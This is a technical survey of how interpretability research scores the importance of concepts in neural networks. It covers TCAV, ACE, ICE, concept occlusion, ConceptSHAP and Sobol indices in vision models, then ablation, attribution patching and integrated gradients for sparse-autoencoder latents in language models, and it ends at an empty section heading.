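# Scoring the importance of concepts: from TCAV, occlusion and Sobol indices to attribution for sparse-autoencoder features

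## Concepts, dictionaries and what an importance score is for

Concept-based interpretability explains a neural network through units a person can recognise, such as stripes, a wheel or a police logo. Single neurons make poor units because each one usually responds to a mixture of things, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes for a given input. An extraction method finds these directions, and an importance score then rates how much each one matters to the model's output.

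Early methods required people to choose the concepts. Someone who suspected that an image classifier relied on stripes had to collect pictures of stripes before testing the idea. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argued in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that people may fail to think of the right concepts to test, and proposed ACE, a method that finds concepts without labels. Scoring importance becomes more pressing when concepts are extracted automatically, because nobody had any prior reason to think the model relies on them.

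### Writing activations as sums of concepts

Pick one layer of the model and cut there. Let h be everything from the input up to that layer and g everything from the layer to the output, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). For one input the activation a = h(x) is a vector of p numbers. Stacking the activations of n inputs as rows gives a matrix A. An extraction method looks for k concept directions, which form the columns of a dictionary V, and for a matrix of coefficients U, such that

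A ≈ UVᵀ.

For a single input this means a ≈ u₁v₁ + … + u_k v_k, where the coefficient u_i is the amount of concept i in that input. A photograph of a police van might get 2 units of "tyre", 3 of "asphalt" and none of "dog face". (The original papers use other letters. The CRAFT paper, for example, swaps g and h and writes W for the dictionary.)

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods all solve the same problem. They choose U and V to minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the summed squared error of the reconstruction, and differ only in what they allow U and V to be:

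- k-means clustering, used in ACE: each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): the directions in V are orthogonal and have unit length (VᵀV = I), and coefficients may take either sign.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), used in ICE and CRAFT: no entry of U or V is negative.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs): a neural network ψ computes the coefficients, U = ψ(A), and at most K of them differ from zero on any input.

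These constraints lead to different ideas of what a concept is. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, runs each segment through the network separately, clusters the resulting activations and discards outliers. A concept is the centre of a cluster. Because k-means assigns each segment to only one cluster, a segment that shows a tyre on asphalt has to count as either tyre or asphalt.

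Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, noticed that k-means was a crude matrix factorisation and replaced it with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Their method, ICE, factorises the activations at every position of the image separately. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, argued that this makes grass at the top of a picture a different concept from grass at the bottom, so CRAFT takes random crops and averages the activations over positions before factorising. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the activation. Non-negativity means that concepts can add up but not cancel, so they tend to resemble parts.

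UVᵀ only approximates A. On a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues found relative reconstruction errors of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The share of coefficients at zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means, so sparser codes reconstructed worse here. The error affects importance scores because Fel and colleagues compute them by varying u and measuring g(uVᵀ), the output on the reconstruction, whereas the original model computes g(a). As a result, no concept gets credit for anything the reconstruction loses.

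The effect of this loss depends on how g uses the lost part. Zhang and colleagues fed reconstructions from a late layer of a ResNet50 into the rest of the network and found that accuracy fell by 2 to 5% with 30 or more NMF or PCA concepts. Their test considered only the top five classes, which makes it easier than full classification, but the result still suggests that the classifier depended little on much of what the dictionary missed.

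### What sparse autoencoders change

An SAE fits the same template. Its encoder, typically one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity, turns an activation into a code, and its decoder multiplies the code by V. Researchers call each coordinate of the code a latent, and the latent's activation corresponds to u_i.

Current SAE dictionaries are much larger, though. ICE's experiments used between 5 and 50 concepts for each class, and the SAE that illustrated the 2023 framework had ten units. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the hidden layer of current SAEs is from two to over a hundred times the dimension of the activation, which can mean more than 100,000 units. One such dictionary serves all inputs instead of a single class, and only a handful of its latents are active at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*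 (2026) describes the underlying assumption, sparse coding, in which a few items from an overcomplete dictionary generate each data point. An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions.

People accept dictionaries of this size because they work well as compression. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared SAEs with older factorisation methods on four large vision models and found that SAEs had lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity. Some error remains, so a = uVᵀ + e, where e belongs to no latent.

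A person can look through ten concepts and remove each in turn, but nobody does this for 100,000, so in practice the importance scores determine which latents anyone examines. Scoring also takes more compute. Measuring removals directly requires a separate run of g for every latent active on the input, and repeating this over a large dataset soon takes enough compute to make faster gradient-based approximations attractive.

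SAEs also have a stability problem. When Fel and colleagues retrained the same SAE on the same data with a different random seed and matched the two dictionaries as well as possible, the average cosine similarity between partners was about 0.5 (1 would mean identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). As a first approximation, they interpret this as half of the concepts surviving and half being new, though an average of 0.5 would equally fit a dictionary in which every direction had moved part of the way. In their example, where the similarity was 0.58, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in the other. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the same change to a concept then produces different changes to the activations. An importance score thus applies to a latent in one particular dictionary. Saying that the model relies on the concept is a stronger claim,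 which needs some evidence that the concept would reappear if the SAE were retrained.

### Why extraction does not settle importance

The quantity that extraction minimises contains A, U and V, but not g. Two classifiers with the same h and different g would therefore get the same dictionary from the same images, even if one ignored a concept that the other depended on entirely. The dictionary can depend on g only through the choice of images, as in CRAFT, which collects the images that the model assigns to the class.

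Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, where a "grass" concept may help to describe the network's activations without helping the network to name the breed. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the photograph has 4 units of "grass" and 2 of "dog face", and g adds 3 points to the St Bernard score for each unit of dog face and nothing for grass. If the two directions have equal length, grass makes up the larger part of the activation but contributes nothing to the score.

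Something similar happened in ACE. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments should form a coherent cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues scored each concept with TCAV, which measures the share of the class's images on which a small step along the concept direction raises the class score. They found that asphalt was unimportant and the lettering "Police" was important.

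Extraction can also leave a concept out of the dictionary, and no importance score can then recover it. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and as the 2023 framework paper notes, a dog's head that appears in every image of a dog class may vary too little to get its own direction.

CRAFT warns against judging importance by looking at the concepts, because those that make sense to people need not be the ones the model uses, and it is easy to invent an explanation for a plausible picture. For example, ACE's top concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, although most people would expect the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them, so a classifier could do well by relying on jerseys alone.

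### What the number can mean

An importance score requires a definition of importance, and definitions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as important for a class if its presence is necessary for the correct prediction. Fel and colleagues ask how a variation in the coefficients changes the output. A concept can easily affect the output without being necessary, for instance when a van has both a police logo and a blue light and either would have been enough for the correct prediction. The second definition also leaves several things unspecified.

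An importance score can describe a single input (a local score) or a whole class or dataset (a global one). TCAV is global. Other scores are computed for each input, and researchers must choose how to combine them. The 2023 framework uses two summaries: prevalence, how often a concept is the most important one on an image, and reliability, how accurate the model is on those images. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept on about 90% of the images. Where "a pile of round, yellow objects" was most important, the model was right only 40% of the time, which a single average score per concept would not show.

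Some scores show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score, while others report only the size of its influence. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that hiding part of an input can raise the class score, so an input can contain evidence against a class, which an absolute value conceals. Signed scores can also mislead when averaged, because positive and negative values can cancel to zero for a concept that matters on every image.

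Importance rankings depend most on whether the score measures the effect of a small change or of a removal. Ancona and colleagues show that the two can disagree in even a simple linear model, where final capital from two investments is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment adds $10 to final capital, against $1.05 for the first, so the second is far more important by slope. But if someone invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, removing the first would reduce final capital by $105,000 and removing the second would reduce it by $10,000. The first is then far more important by removal, and both rankings are correct.

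This comes up constantly with SAEs, because most latents are zero on any given input. Setting such a latent to zero changes nothing, yet a small step along its direction might change the output a lot. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes plain gradients as measures of sensitivity and calls them unsuitable for showing what a feature contributed. That seems right for explaining a decision already made, but someone who wants to alter the model's behaviour may want to measure sensitivity.

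*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately, and notes that a slope must be multiplied by the input to estimate an effect. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that, on its formal definitions, no map with one number per input feature can satisfy both notions. Much of this literature calls the small-change kind "local" and the removal kind "global", but these terms don't refer to whether a score covers one image or a whole class.

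### Removal needs a baseline

Removing a concept means replacing its coefficient with another value, called the baseline. The usual baseline is zero, for both pixels and concepts. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that removal-type methods always have a baseline, even when it is unstated. *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes the baseline as representing "no information" and calls choosing it one of the critical decisions.

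Zero is an awkward baseline for pixels because black is a colour like any other. For a non-negative coefficient, zero has a clearer meaning, the absence of the concept, but it is still not neutral. If every image in a dog class contains between 4 and 6 units of "dog head" and the image at hand contains 5, the concept gets credit for all five units against a baseline of zero, but almost none against the class average. The zero baseline suits the question of why the model classified the image as a dog at all, while the average suits the question of why this image scored higher than other dogs. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) mentions averaging over several baselines so that no single one dominates, though this blends the two questions.

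Anyone given a ranked list of concepts should therefore ask what the score behind it measures, and whether another reasonable score would have produced the same list. If the lists differ, it is hard to tell which is right. Ancona and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation may come from a bad score or from a good score applied to an odd model, and that people tend to prefer whichever explanation matches their expectations. Ranking jerseys above the ball looks like a mistake, but finding out whether it is one requires testing the model itself.

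## How vision methods scored concepts: TCAV, occlusion, Shapley values and Sobol indices

The jersey ranking came from TCAV, the first importance score for concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV two years before ACE. Later methods first automated the search for concepts and then replaced the score.

### TCAV

To test whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. A small collection can be enough. For one class, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search. The researchers run every picture through the network up to a chosen layer, then train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The classifier's decision boundary is a hyperplane in activation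 space, and the concept direction v is the vector perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call v a concept activation vector (CAV), a name that later papers also use for directions from a factorisation.

Now take a zebra photograph x with activation a = h(x), and let g_c be the part of the network that turns this activation into the score for class c. The score here is the logit, the number that the network computes before converting scores into probabilities. The directional derivative

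S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [g_c(a + εv) − g_c(a)] / ε = ∇g_c(a) · v

is the rate at which the class score rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images X_c on which this rate is positive:

TCAV = |{x ∈ X_c : S(x) > 0}| / |X_c|.

A score of 0.9 for stripes means that on 90% of the zebra photographs, a tiny step in the stripes direction would raise the zebra score. The scores take little compute because the gradient ∇g_c(a) does not depend on the concept. One forward and one backward pass per image are enough for any number of concepts, and each additional concept requires only training a linear classifier and taking some dot products.

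A linear classifier returns a direction for any set of pictures, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore train it repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures, and drop the concept if a two-sided t-test doesn't show that its mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

The runs differ only in their random pictures, so the test doesn't show whether another 30 pictures of stripes would have led to the same score. With 500 runs, even small departures from 0.5 become significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the standard error is below 0.01, and a mean of 0.53 passes easily. Passing the test is evidence that the direction has a consistent relation to the class, but the relation may be weak.

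The direction can also capture more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of suits and ties. A TCAV score for "CEO" therefore partly measures sensitivity to pinstripes. They partly address this by training the classifier against related concepts instead of random pictures, such as stripes against dots and meshes, so that the direction excludes what all textures have in common.

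Even so, the scores can be useful to someone who knows the subject. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a relatively high score for grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. Consistent with this, the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she wanted to tell it to put less weight on these aneurysms.

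TCAV's main weakness for ranking concepts is that its score, the fraction of images with a positive derivative, ignores the derivative's size. Suppose moving along direction A raises the class score by 0.01 per unit on all of 100 images, while moving along B raises it by 5 per unit on 80 images and lowers it by 0.1 on the other 20. TCAV gives A a score of 1.0 and B only 0.8, although the average slope for B is about 400 times larger. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the derivative's sign and that a different metric could include its size. They preferred the fraction because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

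### ACE and ICE: the same derivative, used differently

ACE kept the TCAV score and automated the collection of examples. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images for each class, in these steps:

1. Segment each image three times with SLIC, a fast method that groups similar neighbouring pixels, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class, ranging from whole objects to patches of texture.
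2. Resize every segment to the input size of the network (Inception-V3), with grey filling, and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Cluster the activations with k-means into 25 groups.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each cluster centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 survive. Drop clusters that are too rare. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images, or from more than a quarter if it also has more members than there are images. It also stays if it has over twice as many members as there are images.
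5. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV, with their segments in place of the hand-picked pictures.

The first four steps don't depend on TCAV, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other importance score could replace it. The choice of score affects which concepts rank highest. For one class, ACE found three concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high TCAV scores. This is expected because TCAV uses slopes, and a step along any of the three directions can raise the class score. But if the three are interchangeable to the network, removing one might change very little.

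In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues write ACE's score in dictionary notation as the gradient of g(uVᵀ) with respect to the coefficient u_i. By the chain rule, this equals ∇g · v_i, the same directional derivative, except that the gradient is taken at the reconstruction instead of the original activation. The vector v_i is also different, because it is the cluster centre, whereas TCAV uses the normal of a classifier. The centre and the normal can point in noticeably different directions, because only the normal depends on what the random pictures look like.

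The framework also lists ICE as a user of the TCAV score. That is only half right. Zhang and colleagues take the derivative from TCAV, but average its value instead of counting how often it is positive:

w_i = average over a of lim_{ε→0} [g_c(a + εv_i) − g_c(a − εv_i)] / 2ε,

where a runs over the activations at every position of every image. Sign and magnitude both survive, so ICE would rank B above A in the example with 100 images.

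Zhang and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, for a reason that also exposes a problem with the fraction. After this layer, a network such as ResNet50 only averages over positions and applies one linear map with weights W and bias b. The slope for concept i is then v_i · W, the same for every image, and the class score splits exactly into

class score = Σ_i ū_i (v_i · W) + (residual · W) + b,

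where ū_i is the coefficient of concept i averaged over positions and the residual is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For a single image, ICE can therefore report how many points each concept contributed, its coefficient times its weight. TCAV's fraction is nearly useless in this layer. If the slope is the same on every image, every concept scores either 0 or 1, and all concepts with a positive weight tie for first place.

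In earlier layers, the slope varies between images and w_i is only its average, so Zhang and colleagues apply their method at the end of the network.

### Occlusion in concept space

Occlusion is older than TCAV. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus slid a patch across an image, covering a few pixels at a time, and recorded how the output changed. Fel and colleagues carried this over to concepts in the 2023 framework:

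φ_i(u) = g(uVᵀ) − g(u_{[i=0]}Vᵀ),

where u_{[i=0]} is the coefficient vector with u_i set to zero. In practice one decodes the full vector and runs g, then sets u_i to zero, decodes again and reruns g. The difference is the number of points that the class score loses without the concept, and it is negative if the concept counted against the class. An image with k concepts takes k + 1 runs, 26 for 25 concepts. The first part of the network runs only once, so this is fast if the cut lies near the output.

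The procedure assumes that g responds to an edited activation as it would to a real one. If the training images nearly always showed tyres on asphalt, an activation with tyres and no asphalt may be unlike anything g received in training, and part of the measured change could come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of asphalt. Gradients avoid this problem because an infinitesimal step stays close to a real activation.

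Occlusion also removes one concept at a time, which gives misleading results when concepts are redundant. Suppose either the police logo or the blue light on the van is enough to add 6 points to the class score, and having both adds nothing further. Removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an importance of 0, although removing both would lower the score by 6 points. If both are instead required for the 6 points, each gets an importance of 6, and the scores add up to 12 for an effect of 6. Occlusion therefore does respond to interactions, but only as they occur when every other concept is at full strength.

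### ConceptSHAP: averaging over subsets

One way around this is to measure a concept's contribution alongside many different combinations of other concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) did this with a score called ConceptSHAP in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They also objected that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be insufficient to explain the model's predictions, so they first scored a whole set of concepts and then divided that score among its members.

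The score of a set S is its completeness, η(S). To compute it, Yeh and colleagues take the inner product of each concept direction with the activation at each position of the image, set values below a threshold to zero, and normalise. They then train a small network r (two layers, 500 hidden units) to map these numbers back to a full activation, which they feed into the unchanged rest of the model. Completeness compares the resulting accuracy with that of the original model:

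η(S) = (accuracy from S − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

A value of 1 means the concepts carry enough information to match the model, and 0 means they do no better than guessing.

To split η among concepts, ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. For a full set C of k concepts, it is

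s_i = Σ_{S ⊆ C∖{i}} [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ].

The Shapley value of concept i is the average rise in completeness when i is added, taken over every order in which the concepts can be added one by one. These values add up to the completeness of the full set. If the logo alone and the light alone each give full completeness, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

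Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need to evaluate concepts in sets with a model that computes XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its k concepts is present. Each concept is present with probability ½, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can still only guess the output, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added and then jumps to 1. By symmetry, each concept gets a score of 1/k. Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV might miss such concepts because it assumes a first-order relation. In a smooth version of the model, increasing a concept raises the output on half of the class's images and lowers it on the other half, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which counts as no relation in the significance test.

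But ConceptSHAP takes a lot of computation, because the definition of completeness uses a separate best map r for each subset of concepts. Ten concepts have 1,024 subsets, and 25 have over 33 million. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that learning even one map can take a long time. For anything larger than a small dictionary, one has to sample subsets.

A theorem in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* points to a more fundamental objection than the amount of computation required.

 

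For a yes/no concept c and a two-class model f with outputs +1 and −1, the theorem reduces the accuracy term of completeness to

½ + ½ Σ_{ℓ=±1} |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ).

This expression depends only on how well the presence of the concept predicts the model's output. Suppose a model outputs "van" for half of all images, and asphalt appears in 90% of those images and 10% of the rest. The term equals 0.9 even if the model ignores asphalt, because r can learn to predict "van" from asphalt. In a larger set, asphalt would share credit with the concepts that the model does use. Unlike occlusion, completeness therefore doesn't measure how changing the concepts would affect the output.

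*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021), a later work on Shapley values for concepts, represents a concept's absence by setting all its segments in the image to zero or another baseline. This changes the model's input, but it requires full runs of the network and brings back the awkward choice of a pixel baseline.

### CRAFT and the total Sobol index

CRAFT replaced both halves of ACE. Fel and colleagues preferred crops to segments because the grey filling around segments can affect the activations, whereas modern classifiers already train on crops. They extract 25 concepts. If a concept is hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorise those again at an earlier layer. They use an earlier layer because it may still separate the different features of a class, which late layers tend to merge into one direction.

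CRAFT can also show where in an image a concept occurs. The concept coefficients come from an optimisation and have no formula to differentiate directly, so Fel and colleagues differentiate the conditions that the optimal solution must satisfy. This gives the gradient of each coefficient with respect to the pixels, which ordinary heatmap methods can use to locate the concept. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", the sort that people wear to shovel snow from a driveway.

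Fel and colleagues abandoned TCAV as a measure of concept importance because neural networks have noisy gradients. They argue that the noise gets worse the further the chosen layer is from the output. TCAV is especially sensitive to noise because it counts signs. If random fluctuations are larger than a concept's steady effect, the sign flips from image to image and the fraction of positive signs drifts towards 0.5. This is a problem for CRAFT, whose sub-concepts come from earlier layers, but not for ICE in the last layer, where the gradient is constant.

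Their replacement comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a model's inputs drives variation in its output. Draw a random mask m with one number between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiply every coefficient by its number, decode and run the rest of the network:

Y = g((u ⊙ m)Vᵀ),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The total Sobol index of concept i is

S_i^T = E[ Var(Y | all masks but m_i) ] / Var(Y).

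The index is the variance of the output when only m_i varies, averaged over many settings of the other masks and divided by the variance when all masks vary. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits the index to Homma and Saltelli (1996).

The word "total" refers to interactions. The variance of Y splits into a part for each concept alone, a part for each pair, and so on up to all k together:

Var(Y) = Σ_i V_i + Σ_{i<j} V_ij + … + V_{1…k}.

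The total index of concept i is the sum of every part of the variance that involves i, divided by Var(Y). A pair's part counts towards both of its members, so the total indices can sum to more than 1. If the class score is 6 times the larger of the logo and light masks, each concept accounts for 40% of the variance alone and the pair for the remaining 20%, so both have a total index of 0.6. Occlusion gave both 0. The total indices are higher because the masks often weaken the logo and the light together, and then changes in either one affect the score.

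Nobody computes these variances exactly. CRAFT uses an estimator due to Jansen (1999), and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) describes the procedure for image regions. Draw two independent matrices of masks, A and B, with N rows each. For concept i, copy A but take column i from B, and call the result A⁽ⁱ⁾. Row j of A and row j of A⁽ⁱ⁾ then agree on every mask except m_i. The estimate is

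Ŝ_i^T = [ (1/2N) Σ_j (Y(A_j) − Y(A_j⁽ⁱ⁾))² ] / V̂,

where V̂ is the variance of Y across the rows of A. It works because half the expected squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance.

The rows come from a low-discrepancy sequence, which covers the space of masks more evenly than random draws would. According to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), which uses the same index for concepts in text, this makes the estimate converge faster and more steadily.

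Computing both the first-order indices, V_i / Var(Y), and the total indices takes N(k + 2) runs of g. With 25 concepts and N = 32, the setting in the 2023 framework, that is 864 runs per image, compared with 26 for occlusion. This is practical when g is a short final part of a vision model. But 32 rows are few for estimating a variance, and concepts with similar indices could easily change rank if a different set of masks were used.

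Variance has no sign, so the index doesn't indicate whether a concept supports the class or counts against it. If three concepts add 6, 3 and −3 points to a linear class score, their total indices are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so a contribution twice as large gets an index four times as large. The 2023 framework includes another score based on random masks, RISE, which averages the output over runs where concept i is at full strength. Comparing that average with the overall average would recover the sign.

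Dividing by Var(Y) is also a problem when averaging the Sobol index over a class. An image where masking hardly changes the output can have indices as large as one where masking changes it a lot, so both count equally in the average.

A concept's Sobol index also depends on how the masks are distributed. *Sparks of Explainability* says that a variable with a low total index is not important for explaining the decision, but this holds only for the chosen mask distribution. Suppose concept A adds 3 points in proportion to its mask, while concept B adds 4 points as soon as its mask exceeds 0.02. If the masks are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they almost never switch B off, so A gets an index of about 0.71 and B about 0.29. If each mask is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.64. Drawing the masks independently also produces combinations that real images may never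 contain, such as strong tyres with faint asphalt, so the Sobol index, like occlusion, can test the network on unfamiliar activations.

Fel and colleagues supported the switch to Sobol indices with deletion tests, in which the Sobol ranking did better than the TCAV ranking. The table compares the scores' definitions, for k concepts and N rows of masks.

| Score | Question answered | Baseline or perturbation | Sign | Interactions | Model runs |
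|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | On what share of the class's images would a small step along the concept raise the class score? | Infinitesimal step | Direction only, as above or below 0.5 | Only through the slope at the actual activation | One forward and one backward pass per image, for all concepts |
| ICE weight | How steeply does the class score rise along the concept, on average? | Infinitesimal step | Yes | As for TCAV; none in the last layer | As for TCAV; in the last layer the weights alone suffice |
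| Concept occlusion | How many points does this image lose without the concept? | Coefficient set to zero | Yes | Only with all other concepts at full strength | k + 1 runs of g per image |
| ConceptSHAP | How much does the concept add to the information in a set of concepts? | Concept left out of the set, with a new map r | Yes, but for completeness and not for the class score | Averaged over all subsets | Up to 2^k completeness scores, each with its own trained map |
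| Total Sobol index | What share of the output's variance under masking involves the concept? | Random masks between 0 and 1, with zero as baseline | No | All orders, under the chosen masks | N(k + 2) runs of g per image |

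## How SAE latents are scored in language models: ablation, gradients and attribution patching

A language model reads a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To score SAE latents in such a model, researchers first pick a behaviour and express it as one number, the metric m. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of the prompt "The teacher" with the metric

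m = log P("are") − log P("is"),

which is negative as long as the model prefers "is". The metric plays the role that the class score plays in vision, and a latent is important if changing it changes m.

### The indirect effect

Marks and colleagues define importance by removal or replacement, through a quantity called the indirect effect. Let a be the activation of one latent at one position in the prompt (the coefficient u_i of the earlier sections). Run the model on the prompt x and record m. Then run it again, overwrite a with a replacement value a_patch, let the model recompute everything that depends on it, and record m once more. The difference is

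IE = m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x),

where "do" is notation from the study of causality for setting a value by intervention. The word "indirect" comes from the same field. Changing "teacher" to "teachers" in the prompt affects the output through many latents, and the indirect effect measures what passes through one of them.

The replacement value can come from a second, contrasting prompt, here "The teachers". Suppose a latent for singular nouns has an activation of 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". If m is −3 in the ordinary run and −1 after we replace the 4 with 0, the indirect effect is 2, which means the latent had shifted m by 2 towards "is". Researchers call this activation patching when the replacement comes from another prompt, and ablation when it is zero or an average.

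A contrasting prompt makes the score specific to one difference between the two prompts. A latent that responds to any noun, singular or plural, has about the same activation on both. Patching it changes almost nothing, so it scores near zero even if the model could not finish the sentence without it. The same thing happens in the dog-head example, where the baseline is the class average instead of another prompt.

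Scores also depend on which prompt receives the patch. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) overwrite activations on the original prompt with values from the contrasting one, but consider the reverse equally valid. The two directions can give very different scores when components are redundant. In the police van example, removing the logo does not lower the score while the blue light remains, but adding the logo to a picture with neither raises it by the full 6 points.

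When there is only one prompt, Marks and colleagues use zero as the baseline. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) defends this choice for latents but calls it unprincipled for neurons. An SAE's decoder adds a constant vector, the bias, to the weighted sum of directions. Training tends to make a latent active only where it moves part of the activation away from its mean, so a latent at zero indicates that this part of the activation is not unusual. The argument is reasonable for latents that are rarely active. It fails for a latent that is active on almost every token, because that latent is part of the average activation and removing it makes the activation unusual.

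### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate run for every latent and position with an estimate from calculus. Treat m as a function of one latent's activation, with the rest of the model recomputed as before, and expand it around the actual value a:

m(a_patch) = m(a) + (a_patch − a) · ∂m/∂a + ½ (a_patch − a)² · ∂²m/∂a² + …

Subtracting m(a) and dropping everything after the slope term gives

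IE ≈ (a_patch − a) · ∂m/∂a.

In the teacher example, suppose the slope at the actual activation is −0.6. The estimate is then (0 − 4) × (−0.6) = 2.4, compared with the measured value of 2.

Computing this for all latents takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a_patch. The backward pass starts from m and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, as in training, to compute the slope of m with respect to every intermediate activation. A zero baseline removes the need for the forward pass on the contrasting prompt. Kramár and colleagues credit the method to Nanda (2022) and trace the underlying expansion to work from 2016 and 2017.

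Attribution patching needs a metric with a non-zero slope at the starting point. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain that the method therefore fails with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a popular measure of how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero in the unpatched run, so that run is a minimum, where all slopes and therefore all scores are zero. A difference of log-probabilities avoids the problem.

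If m is linear in a, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the error depends on how much m curves between a and a_patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits this error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller remainder. One extra computation with second derivatives can give the quadratic term.

Attribution patching goes wrong most obviously when m is flat around the latent's current activation. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 5.5 and then stays constant, and the latent's activation is 10. Setting the activation to zero lowers m by 5.5, but the slope at 10 is zero, so attribution patching gives the latent zero importance. Kramár and colleagues describe this problem for attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions. An attention weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes in its inputs, although a large change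 could reverse it.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients address this by measuring the slope at several points between the two values and taking the average:

IE ≈ (a_patch − a) · (1/N) Σ_α ∂m/∂a, evaluated at αa + (1 − α)a_patch.

Marks and colleagues use N = 10 steps, with α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, so the points start at the replacement value and stop one step short of the actual value. (Their printed formula omits the division by N, which multiplies every score by ten but doesn't change the ranking.) In the example with the flat stretch, the points are 0, 1, …, 9. The slope is 1 at six of them and 0 at the other four, so the average slope is 0.6 and the estimate is −6, close to the true value of −5.5.

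If only one latent moves along the path, taking more steps brings the estimate arbitrarily close to the indirect effect, because the integral of a function's slope is the change in the function. But moving one latent at a time again requires separate runs for each latent. Moving all the latents of a layer together takes fewer runs, and the slope for each latent is then measured with the others also moved part of the way. These scores add up to the effect of replacing the whole layer, but they can differ from the indirect effects of the individual latents no matter how many steps one takes.

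Latents in different layers need separate runs because changing an early latent changes the later ones. Marks and colleagues note that the extra computation grows with both N and the number of successive stages in the model. They used Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Counting the embedding as one stage and each layer as two gives 13 stages, or about 130 gradient computations per prompt instead of one. This was feasible because the model is small. A compromise is to use a single slope, taken at the midpoint. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that this usually estimated the effect of swapping a model's whole activation at one position more accurately than the slope at the starting point.

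### The Sparse Feature Circuits procedure

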